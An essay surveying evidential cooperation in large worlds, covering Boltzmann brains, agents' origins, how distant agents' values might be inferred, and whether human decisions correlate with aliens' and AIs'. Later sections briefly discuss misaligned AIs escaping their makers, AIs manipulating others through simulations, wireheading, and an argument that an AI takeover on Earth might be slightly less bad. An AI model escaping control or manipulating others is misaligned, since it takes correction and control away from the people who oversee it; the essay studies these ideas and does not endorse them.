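Carroll thinks you cannot reject the long-lived universe just because you are plainly not a brain floating in space. In a universe that lasts long enough, chance also produces people with arms, offices and telescopes, and their telescopes may even pick up radiation that looks as though it came from the big bang. Most observers with exactly your evidence would be fluctuations of this kind. Checking the radiation again would not rule this out, because most observers who remembered checking twice would also be fluctuations.

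Carroll's own objection is that nobody could have good reason to believe such a theory. Suppose a physicist concludes from her data that she is probably a random fluctuation. Then her memories of the data, and everything she knows about physics, probably came together by chance. She therefore has no reason to trust them or the theory she inferred from them. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, because they cannot be both true and justifiably believed. He grants that one of them might be true, but recommends giving them a probability of zero, or very close to it, before looking at any evidence.

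*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) also describes these theories as unstable, because we have to trust our senses to construct any theory of cosmology. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that they are unstable but thinks the argument is unnecessary. He holds that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule them out, because we can compare how probable different theories make our observations.

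Both physicists reject theories in which Boltzmann brains dominate. Neither argument shows that no Boltzmann brains exist, so it is still worth asking whether one could be a partner in ECL.

### Can a Boltzmann brain be a partner?

A Boltzmann brain could do surprisingly well on the checklist. Suppose one formed as an exact copy of your brain at this moment. If you want less suffering everywhere, so does the copy, and you could help fulfil that wish. If it lasted long enough to consider the argument for ECL, it would probably reach the same conclusion as you. Its decisions and yours might be as strongly correlated as any two agents' decisions could be.

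But the copy cannot help anyone, because it is alone in nearly empty space and, according to *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations*, disintegrates after a short while. Many such copies might not last long enough to finish a thought. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) distinguishes long-lasting brains from "brief brains", which exist only for a moment, and calculates that brief brains form at a much higher rate. They would outnumber ordinary observers if the universe's spacetime volume were more than about e^(10^42) times that of the region where ordinary observers live.

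A Boltzmann brain benefits nobody by cooperating, unlike the people Luca helped, who could at least help others. So you have no reason to do anything differently because of it, however strongly its decision correlates with yours.

Oesterheld's reason for ignoring Boltzmann brains is therefore sound, but it does not apply to larger fluctuations. Carroll expects a universe with endless fluctuations to produce Boltzmann people, solar systems and galaxies too, and he mentions a civilization that lasts for a million years. Its first citizens might remember parents who never existed, but they could have farms, laboratories and a sun, and could spend the million years helping others. Such a civilization could meet every condition on the checklist, although its founders and their initial values would have come from chance rather than evolution or design. Selection would then begin to shape their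 descendants.

These civilizations would be much rarer than lone brains. In Carroll's estimate, the fall in entropy is proportional to mass. The Sun weighs about 2 × 10^33 grams, so a fluctuation of that mass would occur at a rate of roughly e^(−10^99). But his long-lived universe lasts for about e^(10^122) seconds, and 10^122 is so much larger than 10^99 that, by his figures, there would still be around e^(10^122) of these fluctuations. Only a small fraction of them would contain a civilization, but if forming one requires a fall in entropy anywhere near this size, Boltzmann civilizations would vastly outnumber ordinary ones.

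If the universe were like this, it would be false that almost all agents have evolved ancestors, even if we counted only agents with the power to help others. Oesterheld's claim therefore requires both that lone brains are powerless and that we have a reason, such as Carroll's or Page's, to reject theories in which fluctuations dominate.

### Agents with no history

A Boltzmann brain has a physical cause, but some agents would have no origin at all if modal realism were true. The philosopher David Lewis defended this view, which holds that every possible world is as real as our own. That would include worlds in which there was never a time before the agents existed. Tegmark has proposed something similar, that every mathematical structure exists physically.

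One such world might consist of a single mind and nothing else. Like a lone Boltzmann brain, this mind could not help anybody.

Another world might have begun five minutes ago, with cities full of people who seem to remember their childhoods. They could be exact duplicates of people on Earth. Although nothing in their world evolved, they would have our values and our ability to help others, so they could be good partners. Like aligned AIs, they would not need a separate place in the compromise, because helping the values of evolved agents already helps theirs.

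The difficult case is a powerful agent whose values resemble nobody else's. Imagine a ruler who has always existed, controls a thousand galaxies and wants them all to be full of one kind of music. She might care about what happens here and be willing to cooperate with anyone who reasons as she does, but we couldn't work out what she wants, because she has no origin to infer it from. We can guess at the values of evolved agents because those values had to be compatible with survival, and at the values of designed agents because somebody had a purpose in making them.

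Modal realism makes the problem worse, because if every possible agent exists, then for each ruler who wants this music there is another who wants silence. Unless some possible worlds deserve more weight than others, we have no reason to favour either ruler, and adding both would not change the compromise.

### Exotic agents and exotic regions

An exotic region, whose physics or history is very unlike ours, need not contain exotic agents, whose values trace back neither to evolution nor to a designer. In some versions of inflation, our universe is one of many bubbles, and the strengths of the basic forces may vary from bubble to bubble. Chemistry as we know it might be impossible in most of them, but natural selection doesn't require carbon, water or any particular force. If something in a bubble can copy itself with small variations, and has enough energy to keep doing so, its descendants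 can evolve.

The same is true of a universe that consists of a grid of cells switching on and off according to a simple rule. Some patterns of cells might produce imperfect copies of themselves and compete for room on the grid. Given enough time, they might evolve into creatures that reason about distant universes. These creatures would be evolved agents even though their bodies and surroundings would have almost nothing in common with ours.

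Exotic agents can also arise in ordinary regions. If our part of the universe lasts forever at a fixed temperature, a Boltzmann brain could one day form in the space where Earth used to be.

| | Evolved agents | Exotic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Region like ours | Humans, and aliens on other planets | A Boltzmann brain in our distant future |
| Exotic region | Creatures that evolved under different physical laws | A ruler with no history |

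Oesterheld limits his claim to conventional views of physics. Someone who believes in many universes with unfamiliar laws could still accept that nearly all agents come from evolution or design, as long as those laws allow selection. She would have more reason for doubt if she believed every possible world is real, since some of those worlds contain agents that came from neither.

### Broad and narrow definitions

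Whether evolution and design cover nearly everyone also depends on how we define them. We could define evolution as any process in which things that last or copy themselves well become common, and design as any way agents bring about other agents. Evolution would then include the patterns on the grid and perhaps the chemical network that fills an ocean. Design would include AIs that somebody made by accident. The main exceptions would be agents that formed by chance and agents that have always existed.

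These definitions cover almost every agent, but we can infer little from them about what an agent wants. The ocean has no offspring to protect or neighbours to deal with. A designer could build an AI that wants almost anything, perhaps unintentionally.

To make predictions, we need narrower definitions. Suppose evolution means natural selection among animals that raise young and live in groups, and design means building a machine that successfully pursues its makers' goals. We could then expect evolved agents to care about their offspring and about companions who return favours, and designed agents to want what their makers wanted. But these definitions would exclude misaligned AIs, the ocean, and any intelligent species whose members live alone and abandon their eggs. Some of these agents might control whole galaxies and be willing to cooperate, so we could not safely ignore them.

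Oesterheld's claim that almost all agents have evolved ancestors is easiest to defend in the broad sense of "evolved". To predict these agents' values, however, he refers readers to work on evolutionary psychology and evolutionary ethics, most of which concerns humans and other social animals. Predictions based on that work are reliable only for agents that evolved in roughly the way we did, and the argument from chains of designers gives us no reason to think that almost all agents have ancestors like that.

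## What can we know about the values in each category?

Sorting agents by origin helps only if we can infer something about an agent's values from its origin. Oesterheld describes two ways to learn about the values of distant agents. We can look at what humans want, especially humans who accept superrationality. We can also study the processes that give agents their values, such as biological and cultural evolution, and work out what those processes would produce elsewhere.

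He recommends combining the two. We can start with the moral attitudes we see on Earth and ask whether evolution would tend to produce each one in other intelligent species. Many species that live in groups and exchange favours would probably come to care about others who return favours. A rule about fasting in a particular month depends on accidents of history, so it should be much rarer.

Inferring alien values from human evolution is risky because people can invent an evolutionary story for almost any human custom, and the stories that make aliens resemble us are tempting. We would also need to think of values that no human holds, which a list of human attitudes can't include.

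### Learning from humans

The ideal sample would be people who act on superrational arguments, but Oesterheld thinks there are too few of them to study statistically. He looks instead at groups who might come to accept the arguments. Philosophers are an obvious choice because they are more likely than most people to have heard of Newcomb's problem. But in the survey he uses, their answers to that problem are only weakly related to their other views. The strongest correlations are about 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the correlation with their answers to the trolley problem is even weaker.

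He also considers readers of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. In its 2012 and 2013 member surveys, about ten times as many people would take only the closed box as would take both boxes. Surveys of this forum and related communities show that members are mostly liberal and worry more about animals than the average person in a rich Western country.

This is weak evidence about aliens. The first people to discuss an idea may pass their other opinions on to those who join them, so superrationalists in another civilization might have very different opinions. Early enthusiasts can also differ from the people who come later. Oesterheld compares them to computer users in 1970, who needed technical skills that most people lacked and were a small minority of users a few decades later. And most superrationalists in the multiverse may be AIs or emulations, which even a perfect survey of humans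 would not cover.

A further difficulty is that ECL concerns what agents want for faraway places, which may differ from what they want at home. Oesterheld found almost no research on how people care about alien civilizations, so he turned to construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think in similar, rather abstract terms about anything distant in space, time or social relation. If the theory is right, people's hopes for the distant future are a rough guide to their hopes for distant planets.

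Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) examined such hopes in *Collective futures*, which reports eight studies with 595 participants in total. Participants imagined society in 2050 after a single change. The first three studies covered climate change mitigation, relaxed abortion laws and legalized marijuana, and the other five covered increases in the power of different religious groups.

The participants rated how this society would differ from today's in three respects:

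- how well it worked, including its crime, inequality, education and technology
- what its people were like, including their warmth, competence and morality
- what its people valued

Bain and colleagues then compared the ratings with what participants supported or intended to do now, such as voting for a Muslim politician. After controlling for the other expectations, they found that only the expectation that people in 2050 would be warmer and more moral was linked to present attitudes across all these topics.

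This result, taken at face value, would matter a great deal for ECL. A utilitarian who wanted to help distant people like these participants should put some effort into making people here kind and honest, even when that doesn't make them happier. Oesterheld found the result surprising and knew of no philosopher who had explicitly discussed such a view.

He lists several later studies with similar results. In one, Bain and a larger team surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries about climate change. People were again more willing to act if they thought that acting would make society more caring and moral, but the prospect of economic and scientific development motivated them too. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) ran two experiments with 1,664 people to test whether justifying climate policy by benefits such as new technology,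 stronger communities and better health would increase support. They concluded that such simple reframing was unlikely to do so. People who support a policy may therefore expect it to improve society's morals partly because they already support it.

Even if the original finding is correct, it may not show that people value morality for its own sake. Participants might have wanted people in 2050 to be caring because caring people make one another happier, and nobody asked them to judge the total welfare in each future. They might also disagree about what being moral involves. Oesterheld gives the example of a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim. He treats the studies as an illustration of how one might investigate distant values. That seems right, because every participant was human and was thinking about a human society.

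### Learning from the processes that shape values

We might learn from cultural evolution which values tend to accompany superrationality. Oesterheld suggests that people whose values are unusual in their own civilization have more to gain from cooperating with strangers, so they may be more interested in the idea. It should also appeal to curious people who enjoy philosophy and to people who are used to describing goals as utility functions. He says these guesses mainly apply to civilizations like ours.

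Finnveden's two basic guesses about aliens are that they want more space and that they want cooperative neighbours. Both are plausible for almost any agent with large ambitions. A species that wants music and a species that wants mathematics can both do more with two galaxies than with one, and both would lose by fighting. The same is true of most misaligned AIs. These guesses don't depend on where an agent came from, so we can be fairly confident of them, but we also don't need to sort agents by origin to make them. They are of limited use because we may know that a species would like another galaxy without knowing what it would want us to do with ours.

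### How accurate do our guesses have to be?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a future shaped by nearly all of them could still be almost worthless if one were missing. In his example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay the single best experience forever. If alien values are equally fragile, knowing roughly what aliens want could be no more useful than knowing nothing about what they want.

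Oesterheld accepts that human values are fragile, but thinks they are less fragile than Yudkowsky believes. A world of repetitive happiness might be dull, but it would be much better than a world full of suffering. An incomplete picture of a species' values could therefore still help us avoid what it would most dislike. He admits that this judgement may reflect his own values, which prioritize preventing suffering.

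He also points out that Yudkowsky was considering how to give an AI human values, which is a different problem from helping distant agents. An AI might know exactly what we want and not care, whereas someone who accepts ECL already wants to help and only lacks information. The designers of an AI also have to satisfy one particular species, while a participant in ECL only needs to benefit many agents of some kind. If she tries to satisfy one species and gets its values wrong, she may still satisfy another.

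If an agent tries to benefit others but gets their values slightly wrong, how often she still benefits someone depends on how values are distributed. If values form small clusters with wide gaps between them, she benefits nobody. If they vary gradually, she benefits agents slightly different from the ones she had in mind. Oesterheld expects a large multiverse to fill some of the gaps we see on Earth. For example, few people on Earth follow the Bible and also fast during Ramadan, but if history had gone a little differently, the Bible might have required the fast, and somewhere in the multiverse it probably does.

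This argument works for small variations on human history, but it gives us little reason to expect a solitary, egg-laying species to have values close to any we would think of aiming at. Construal level theory helps somewhat. If people judge remote things by their main features, their wishes for distant regions should be less sensitive to detail than their wishes for their own lives. Oesterheld thinks other intelligent species probably judge remote things in a similar way, but this too is an inference from research on humans.

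### What designed agents might want

Whole brain emulations should be the easiest designed agents to predict, since they start with the values of the people whose brains were scanned. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* collects guesses about how those values would change, mostly from the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson imagines a competitive economy in which employers make huge numbers of copies of about a thousand exceptionally productive people.

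In such an economy, an emulation who refused to create short-lived copies of herself would have fewer successors than one who didn't mind. Over time, most emulations might come to care about the survival of their group of copies and worry little about the death of any single copy.

Other guesses point in different directions:

| Feature of emulations' lives | Possible effect on their values |
|---|---|
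| They don't need to farm animals or test drugs on them | More concern for animals |
| They can control their surroundings and perhaps their own brains, so they suffer little | Less concern for the suffering of others |
| Most have the mental age of someone of 40 to 50 or older | Less support for war |
| They are poorer than people in rich countries today | More respect for authority and tradition, and more tolerance of war and inequality |
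| They think so fast that a journey through space seems to take ages | Less interest in space |

Oesterheld thinks arguments like these should change our probabilities by single percentage points at most. He has doubts about Hanson's predictions even for Earth, since governments might regulate emulations more than Hanson expects. Hanson's predictions are even harder to apply to other civilizations. A civilization might also build a superintelligent AI first and never have an age of emulations.

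In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld identifies two influences on the values of AIs that aren't copied from a brain: what their makers want and what their makers are technically able to build. If the makers succeed, we can use what we know about evolved species to infer the AI's values. If they fail, the AI's values depend on what went wrong.

Suppose a species wants a world with friendship, art and little suffering, but nobody can express this precisely enough for a machine. Its engineers might settle for a simple substitute, such as making everyone report that they are happy, so many distant AIs might pursue crude versions of what their makers wanted. The engineers might instead tell the AI to work out their values by observing them. An AI might also wirehead, which means it sets its own reward signal to the maximum and cares about little else. We can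 ignore such an AI in ECL, because it doesn't care what happens in our region.

An AI asked to infer its makers' values might decide that it is probably in a simulation run by another AI, which could then arrange the simulation to change what the first AI infers. Oesterheld thinks this risk makes AIs that successfully infer their makers' values less common, and that AIs willing to manipulate others this way would control more resources than we would otherwise expect.

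He thought AI safety research was too young to support firm predictions about how AI values differ from those of evolved beings. Finnveden meets the same problem when he asks whether we could design our AIs so that, if they turned out misaligned, they would at least pursue something that distant misaligned AIs would like. He finds it very hard to tell good changes from bad ones. So if we know only that an agent is a misaligned AI, we can infer little about its values beyond the two general guesses about space and cooperation.

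### Which civilizations survive to shape their regions

We need to know which species end up with the power to act, as well as what each species wants. The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of other civilizations, even though our galaxy contains many stars with planets, some of them older than Earth. Hanson's explanation is a "Great Filter", meaning at least one extremely hard step between lifeless matter and a civilization that spreads through space.

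If the filter is an early step, such as the formation of the first cells, then civilizations are rare, but we learn nothing about their values. A late filter could favour some values over others. For example, suppose 50 peaceful civilizations and 50 warlike ones all have powerful weapons. If 40 of the peaceful ones and 10 of the warlike ones survive, peaceful civilizations will control four fifths of all controlled regions, although they were half of the civilizations that evolved.

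Oesterheld, in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, considers several such obstacles.

| What stops or weakens civilizations | Who gains influence |
|---|---|
| War with weapons of mass destruction | Peaceful civilizations |
| Dangers that require wide coordination, such as global warming or risky experiments | Civilizations that coordinate well and progress carefully |
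| Lack of interest in leaving the home planet | Adventurous civilizations |
| Asteroids and supernovae | Nobody in particular |
| Losing control of an AI | Careful and peaceful civilizations, and the AIs that escaped control |

AIs escaping their makers can't explain the Fermi paradox, because such an AI could itself spread through space, and we would expect to see it. But its escape would still change whose values had power.

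Particular values are hard to infer from these traits. Oesterheld notes that a civilization might be peaceful because it is democratic, tolerates differences, has a world government or is ruled by a planet-wide authoritarian regime. People in these societies might want quite different things for the rest of the universe. He considers the whole list speculative and doesn't expect strong practical conclusions from it without more work.

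*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that some values favour expansion more than others, and that we should expect those values to be more common among the civilizations and AIs that spread most aggressively. *The convergent path to the stars*, which describes itself as a shallow review, adds a series of nearly winner-takes-all races to this argument and concludes that the agents who shape space-faring civilizations probably have a narrower range of values than one might think. If so, we would have fewer possibilities to consider. But winning a race for space isn't evidence that an agent cares about what happens in regions it will never reach, so this kind of selection could produce many powerful agents whom we can't help.

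### Should we fall back on our own values?

Oesterheld reports that many people have told him ECL makes no difference in practice. They argued that we will never be sure how common any other set of values is, so we should promote our own.

He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. If everybody on your planet agreed with you, you would have some reason to think your values were typical of the universe and to give little weight to any particular alternative. But people on Earth disagree about what matters, and whatever you believe, some other view is probably about as common here. So you have no more reason to assume that your view is widespread in the universe than that the other view is.

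This is a good reason to give weight to other values that humans hold. It is a weaker reason to give weight to values we have only guessed at, because we know that at least one evolved species can produce human values and have no such evidence for the values of a hypothetical alien. Oesterheld concedes that we still can't tell what ECL recommends on abortion, mass surveillance or the death penalty. He makes two suggestions for how to act despite this.

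The first is to favour widely shared values. Suppose ten species each have one unit of effort to spend. Each values a unit spent on its own traditions at 2 and a unit spent on reducing suffering anywhere at 1, and cares nothing for the others' traditions. A species that considers only its own effort will choose its traditions. But if all ten reason alike and so choose alike, each gets 2 if they support their own traditions and 10 if they reduce suffering. They can see this without knowing anything about one another's traditions.

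Whether a species gains from cooperation depends on how much it cares about its own traditions compared with other things. It might care mostly about its traditions until they are secure and only then about anything else, in which case it would resist giving them up. A species that cared only about its traditions would lose by cooperating. Some local loyalties may carry no weight to begin with, since for every agent who likes a particular nation or religion there may be another who dislikes it. Some widely shared values might also protect local ones, as when people want to preserve cultures other than their own.

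Finnveden gives an example of how large the effect could be. Some people think a good future requires many things that are specific to humans, while a bad future requires only suffering. They might expect many more distant agents to share their concern about suffering than to share their idea of a good future. Suppose ten times as many do, but their decisions correlate half as strongly with ours on average. Then work on suffering becomes

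10 × 1/2 = 5

times as valuable as it was before. If only twice as many agents shared the concern, the same reduction in correlation would cancel the advantage completely.

Nobody has measured either number. Concern about suffering may be common among evolved species, but emulations who rarely suffer might lose it, and a misaligned AI might never have had it. If such agents control most regions, the figure of ten could be much too high.

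Oesterheld also suggests leaving the details to successors who will know more. We could support research on distant values, spread the idea of ECL, or try to ensure that future AIs cooperate with distant agents. All of these could benefit other participants even though we don't know what they want. Finnveden agrees that future people will be better placed than we are, because they will know more about other values and will face immediate decisions about how to use large parts of the universe. For now, he thinks it is more important that humanity becomes a healthy civilization that is good at philosophy.

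Finnveden warns that our successors could also learn too much. If they discovered exactly how distant agents behave, they would be in the same position as the player who met the postal worker. Oesterheld thinks rational agents should avoid this by committing to cooperate before they learn what others do.

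## Are our decisions evidence about those of aliens and AIs?

Knowing what a distant species wants is useful in ECL only if our decision to help it is also evidence that other agents help us. People who accept the basic idea disagree about how similar two agents must be for one's decision to be evidence about the other's. If only near-copies of us are similar enough, ECL would exclude most evolved aliens and AIs, but if having understood the same argument is enough, it could include almost any kind of mind.

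### Can agents with different values reason alike?

ECL requires agents who reason as we do but want something different. Few such agents would exist if good reasoning led everyone to the same values. Some moral realists, who think there are moral facts just as there are facts about chemistry, believe that any sufficiently rational agent would discover those facts and act on them. If they are right, all agents rational enough to accept ECL would have the same goals.

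Oesterheld argues that an agent's values are largely independent of how it makes decisions. A decision theory takes an agent's goals as given and ranks its options, so agents with very different goals can use the same one. He illustrates this with a donation game for sadists, who care only about torturing others and play for opportunities to do so. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the original game, but in hours instead of dollars. Twenty sadists who all send C get 38 hours each, while twenty who all send D get 5 each. If they know that they reason alike, they have the same reason to send C as anyone else, even if they feel no sympathy for the other players.

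The example shows that an agent with almost any values could accept superrationality, but it does not show how often each combination of values and reasoning occurs. A child of any height could be good or bad at mathematics, yet in a primary school the taller children are generally better at it because they are older. Similarly, if the same kind of history tends to produce both our way of reasoning and our values, agents who reason as we do will tend to share our values.

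### Do we correlate only with close copies?

Someone who has read different books than you, or was tired when she heard the argument, could easily decide differently, unlike an exact copy of you. Sympathy for superrationality is only a small part of how a person thinks, so it may be very rare for two people to reason similarly enough for one's decision to be evidence about the other's. If your decisions were evidence only about those of near-copies, ECL would hardly ever change what you should do, because near-copies share nearly all of your values.

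Oesterheld thinks the correlation between decisions extends beyond close copies. If a copy of you had one memory that you lack, your decision would still be very good evidence about the copy's. As the differences accumulate, the evidence gets weaker, but there is no obvious point at which it disappears. In Hofstadter's example, two schoolchildren who differ in almost every way still get the same answer to a division problem.

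Weak correlations can also add up. Suppose that if you decide to help, 1,000 near-copies help who otherwise wouldn't, and each of 10 million other agents is 0.1 percentage points more likely to help. The expected number of extra helpers among the other agents is then 10,000, ten times the number among the near-copies.

Chi and Aldred give a reason to expect some correlation between decisions even across species. If there is one correct way to reason, agents who reason well should converge on it. If there isn't, successful agents should still end up reasoning in similarly effective ways. Either way, some agents elsewhere should conclude that it is rational to cooperate with a copy, extend this to agents who are less similar, and arrive at something like ECL. They acknowledge that others contest this argument.

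They also point out that the agents most like us may be the least useful partners. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, there are close copies of us in other branches, and our decisions are strong evidence about theirs. But these copies are no more powerful than we are, and because they share our values, most of what they would do anyway is good by our values. Misaligned superintelligences might be able to do far more for our values, but our decisions may give us hardly any evidence about theirs.

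### Why the ratio matters more than the strength

Counting only the extra agents who help you ignores what you lose when distant agents who share your values help others too. Chi and Aldred compare the gain with this loss in an example with a million agents, of whom 10,000, including you, share your values. Each agent can keep $1 for her own values or produce $3 to be divided equally among everyone's values. Your decision raises the probability that another agent decides the same way by 0.002 if she shares your values and by 0.001 if she doesn't.

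| Where the money for your values comes from | If you keep | If you share |
|---|---|---|
| Your own act | $1 | $0.03 |
| Other agents with your values | 9,999 × 0.002 × $1 = about $20 | 9,999 × 0.002 × $0.03 = about $0.60 |
| Agents with different values | Nothing | 990,000 × 0.001 × $0.03 = $29.70 |
| Total | About $21 | About $30 |

Your side gets $0.03 of each $3 because you and the agents who agree with you make up one hundredth of all agents. You should share, because doing so raises the expected amount going to your values by about $9. Almost all of this money comes from agents who want something else, and almost all of what your side loses is money that agents who agree with you would have kept.

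If both correlations were half as strong, the total from keeping would fall to about $11 and the total from sharing to about $15, so sharing would still be better. If only the correlation with agents who have different values were half as strong, sharing would bring in about $15 and keeping would still bring in $21. As with Finnveden's paperclip and staple lovers, the better choice depends on the ratio between the two correlations.

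| Correlation with agents who have different values, compared with those who share yours | Expected from keeping | Expected from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $21 | $60 |
| 50% | $21 | $30 |
| 34% | $21 | $21 |
| 10% | $21 | $7 |

These figures depend on how much sharing produces. At a ratio of 10%, sharing would be better only if each $1 given up produced nearly $10 for the group instead of $3.

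The strength of the correlations does matter when there are too few agents to make up for weak ones. If both correlations were 100 times weaker, you could expect $1.20 from keeping and $0.33 from sharing, because your own dollar would be most of the money at stake. With 100 times as many agents of each kind, sharing would again be better than keeping.

In a draft of the explainer, *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, Chi Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil state the assumptions under which every agent faces the same choice. All sets of values must be equally common, and nobody's goals may help or hinder anyone else's. But an agent whose values were unique could expect $1 from keeping and less than a cent from sharing, so she should keep. Our decision to share would then be poor evidence about hers, even if she reasoned exactly as we do.

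Chi thinks the real ratio is high enough for ECL to affect what we should do. She and Aldred take no joint position on its size, which they describe as highly contested.

### Finnveden's estimates for humans and aliens

Finnveden approaches the ratio by considering two groups of people on Earth, one that mainly wants to create a very good future and one that mainly wants to prevent suffering. Members of both have thought about ECL in similar ways, so their decisions are relatively likely to be correlated for people with different values.

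Suppose a woman in the first group decides to support work that reduces suffering. Her decision is evidence that distant people in the second group will support good futures, which she wants. It is also evidence that distant people in her own group will divert effort to reducing suffering. If it is equally strong evidence of both, she should be as willing to benefit the other group's values as her own.

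The case for equal strength is that the argument for ECL is nearly the same whichever group you belong to. If it convinces you, that probably has little to do with your values, so people with other values should find it about as convincing.

The case against treating our decisions as evidence about aliens and AIs is that when we see what people decide, we mostly learn how people respond to such arguments. From your own decision, you may learn most about agents who are very similar to you and in very similar situations, and sharing your values may be part of that similarity. Finnveden grants that your decision is the best evidence about someone in exactly your position. He expects most of the effect to come from a much larger group about whom it is weaker evidence, but its members might still tend to share your values.

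He is very uncertain, but suspects that his actions are somewhat weaker evidence about people with different values than about people who share his, but not hugely weaker. Allowing for his uncertainty, he puts the ratio at 10% or more and concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. At exactly 10%, he should give up something worth 1 unit to him if doing so would be worth more than 10 units to them. His estimate of the ratio is a personal judgement and isn't based on any measurement.

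Finnveden would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give the values of random aliens more than half the weight of our own. This affects how bad he thinks human extinction would be, since aliens might eventually settle some of the space we would have used. Even if they were certain to settle all of it, he thinks at least half of the value would be lost.

He gives no lower limit for aliens, and we can't infer one from the 10% figure for humans. The two groups of humans have similar brains, speak the same languages and have often read the same essays about ECL. A species that evolved elsewhere might share none of this. If its members have arrived at ECL, they have followed some of the same reasoning, but we don't know how much evidence that gives us about what they then do.

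### Are AIs too different from us?

Finnveden thinks our decisions are less likely to be evidence about those of misaligned AIs than about those of evolved aliens, because the AIs probably resemble us less. For example, a person today might be deciding which cause to spend her career on, while a misaligned AI that has taken over its planet might be deciding what to build in several galaxies. Finnveden is unsure whether ECL gives us any reason to care more about distant AIs' values.

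If it does, an AI takeover on Earth would be slightly less bad than it seems, as long as many distant cooperating AIs would approve of what our AI wanted. Finnveden thinks the effect is minor and doubts that it could reduce the usefulness of work on preventing misalignment by more than half.

He discusses this further in a separate post, *Are our choices analogous to AI choices?*, where he says that similar considerations come up as with the two groups of humans. We can reconstruct how they might apply to AIs. The argument for ECL doesn't depend on an agent having neurons or having evolved. An AI that wants paperclips could recognise that there are many other agents, that they want different things, and that its own choice is evidence about theirs. It would then face the same choice we do, between pursuing its own goal and compromising.

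On the other hand, someone who first read about ECL last month may decide based on a few vivid examples, while a superintelligence that has studied decision theory for the equivalent of centuries would not. Even if both decide to cooperate, her decision may be evidence mainly about what other people who have just come across the idea will do. Like the player who met the postal worker, the AI may also already know a lot about what other agents do.

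These differences don't apply equally to every AI. A whole brain emulation starts out reasoning like the person who was scanned, so our decisions could be as good evidence about its decisions as about that person's. The decisions of copies of one AI might correlate almost perfectly with one another but hardly at all with ours. Chi and Aldred imagine three copies of a language model that receive nearly identical instructions and know it.

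A weak correlation with a powerful AI could still matter more than a stronger one with a weaker civilization. Suppose our helping raises the probability that an evolved civilization helps us by one in 1,000, and the probability that a misaligned AI does by one in 10,000. If the AI could do 100 times as much for our values, the expected benefit from it would be 10 times as large. But what we would have to give up depends on what the AI wanted from us, and we know little about that.

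### Buhler's argument from shared origins

Jim Buhler accepts ECL in theory but argues that it should not change what people do in practice. He wrote this argument in June 2023 and later posted it with a warning that it may not reflect his current views. He thinks a piece by DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

Buhler calls two agents "decision-entangled" if one's decision is evidence that the other makes the corresponding decision. For simplicity, he treats this as all or nothing. His example is Alice, who wants to spend her career reducing the risk of suffering on a vast scale. He thinks ECL should change her plans only if three things are true:

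- Some of the agents entangled with her have different values.
- She can find out what those values are and how common each is.
- She knows of something she could do that would serve the compromise better than what she would have done anyway.

Buhler concentrates on whether Alice can find out the values of the agents entangled with her. He argues that these agents would be a very biased sample of all superrational agents, so we can't assume that what we learn about superrational agents in general applies to them.

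In his view, two agents need more than the same decision theory to be entangled. They must also have seen compatible evidence and process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about whether they are entangled. Circumstances easily affect human beliefs, so even two versions of Alice might react differently to the argument for ECL if one heard it from a friend while in a good mood and the other heard it from a stranger while in a worse one.

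He then asks whether Alice's decision after lunch is more likely to be entangled with her own decision before lunch or with that of a superrational agent picked at random from the multiverse. He expects everyone to choose Alice's earlier decision. He compares this to finding two animals that look and behave exactly alike. They could have evolved separately, but they are much more likely to have a common ancestor.

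If another agent's decision is correlated with Alice's, that is probably because they share an origin, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture. That origin would also shape their values, so most agents whose decisions are correlated with hers should want roughly what she wants.

Buhler considers two ways to defend ECL against this objection. Alice could set aside the agents who share her values and assume that the rest have typical superrational values. But the rest must also have followed one of the few paths that lead to entanglement with her, and he sees no reason to think agents with different values are equally likely to follow those paths. Alternatively, she could work out where each path leads. Tiny differences along the way might change the result, so she would need extremely detailed simulations, which he expects to use more resources than she could gain from cooperation.

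He concludes that Alice should assume ECL changes nothing until she has strong evidence that it does. Otherwise she will probably give up things she cares about to help agents whose decisions have nothing to do with hers.

### How strong is Buhler's case?

The assumption that entanglement is all or nothing does not matter much. In *Appendix*, a companion to Buhler's 2022 post on one-shot games, Alice is unsure whether she and another player, Bob, are entangled. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

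Let α be the chance that they are entangled, and g the chance that Bob cooperates if they are not. If Alice cooperates, she can expect

3α + 3g(1 − α)

If she defects, she can expect

α + (1 + 3g)(1 − α)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the terms with g and leaves 3α − 1. Alice should therefore cooperate if she thinks the chance of entanglement is more than one third, whatever she expects Bob to do if they are not entangled. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 4, the threshold would be between one third and one half, depending on g.

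The *Appendix* treats being unsure about entanglement as mathematically equivalent to believing in partial entanglement. The threshold of a one-third chance applies to a game with one other player, and it is far too high to expect of a random alien. In a large population, though, Alice could cooperate with agents who each have only a tiny chance of being entangled with her, as long as that chance isn't much smaller than it is for agents who share her values.

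This also limits what we can conclude from the fragility of entanglement. If a change of mood can break the link between Alice and an alien, it can also break the link between Alice and a distant woman who shares her values. Both correlations would be weaker, but the ratio between them might stay the same. Buhler's conclusion depends mainly on his claim that entangled agents usually have similar origins and therefore similar values.

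The first half of that claim is plausible, but the second is weaker because similar origins often produce different values. Sisters who grew up in the same house can disagree about whether creating happy lives matters more than preventing miserable ones. If Alice is entangled mostly with agents with human-like origins, many of them may hold human views other than hers. She could learn roughly what they want by asking people on Earth who share those views. On this reading, his argument counts much more against including alien values than against including other human values.

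It is also debatable whether two agents must process information in similar ways. Suppose an alien reaches all of Alice's beliefs about a game by a completely different route. If the alien also uses her decision theory, it has the same reasons to cooperate as she does, and the route does not seem to matter. Buhler could reply that two very different routes rarely lead to exactly the same beliefs.

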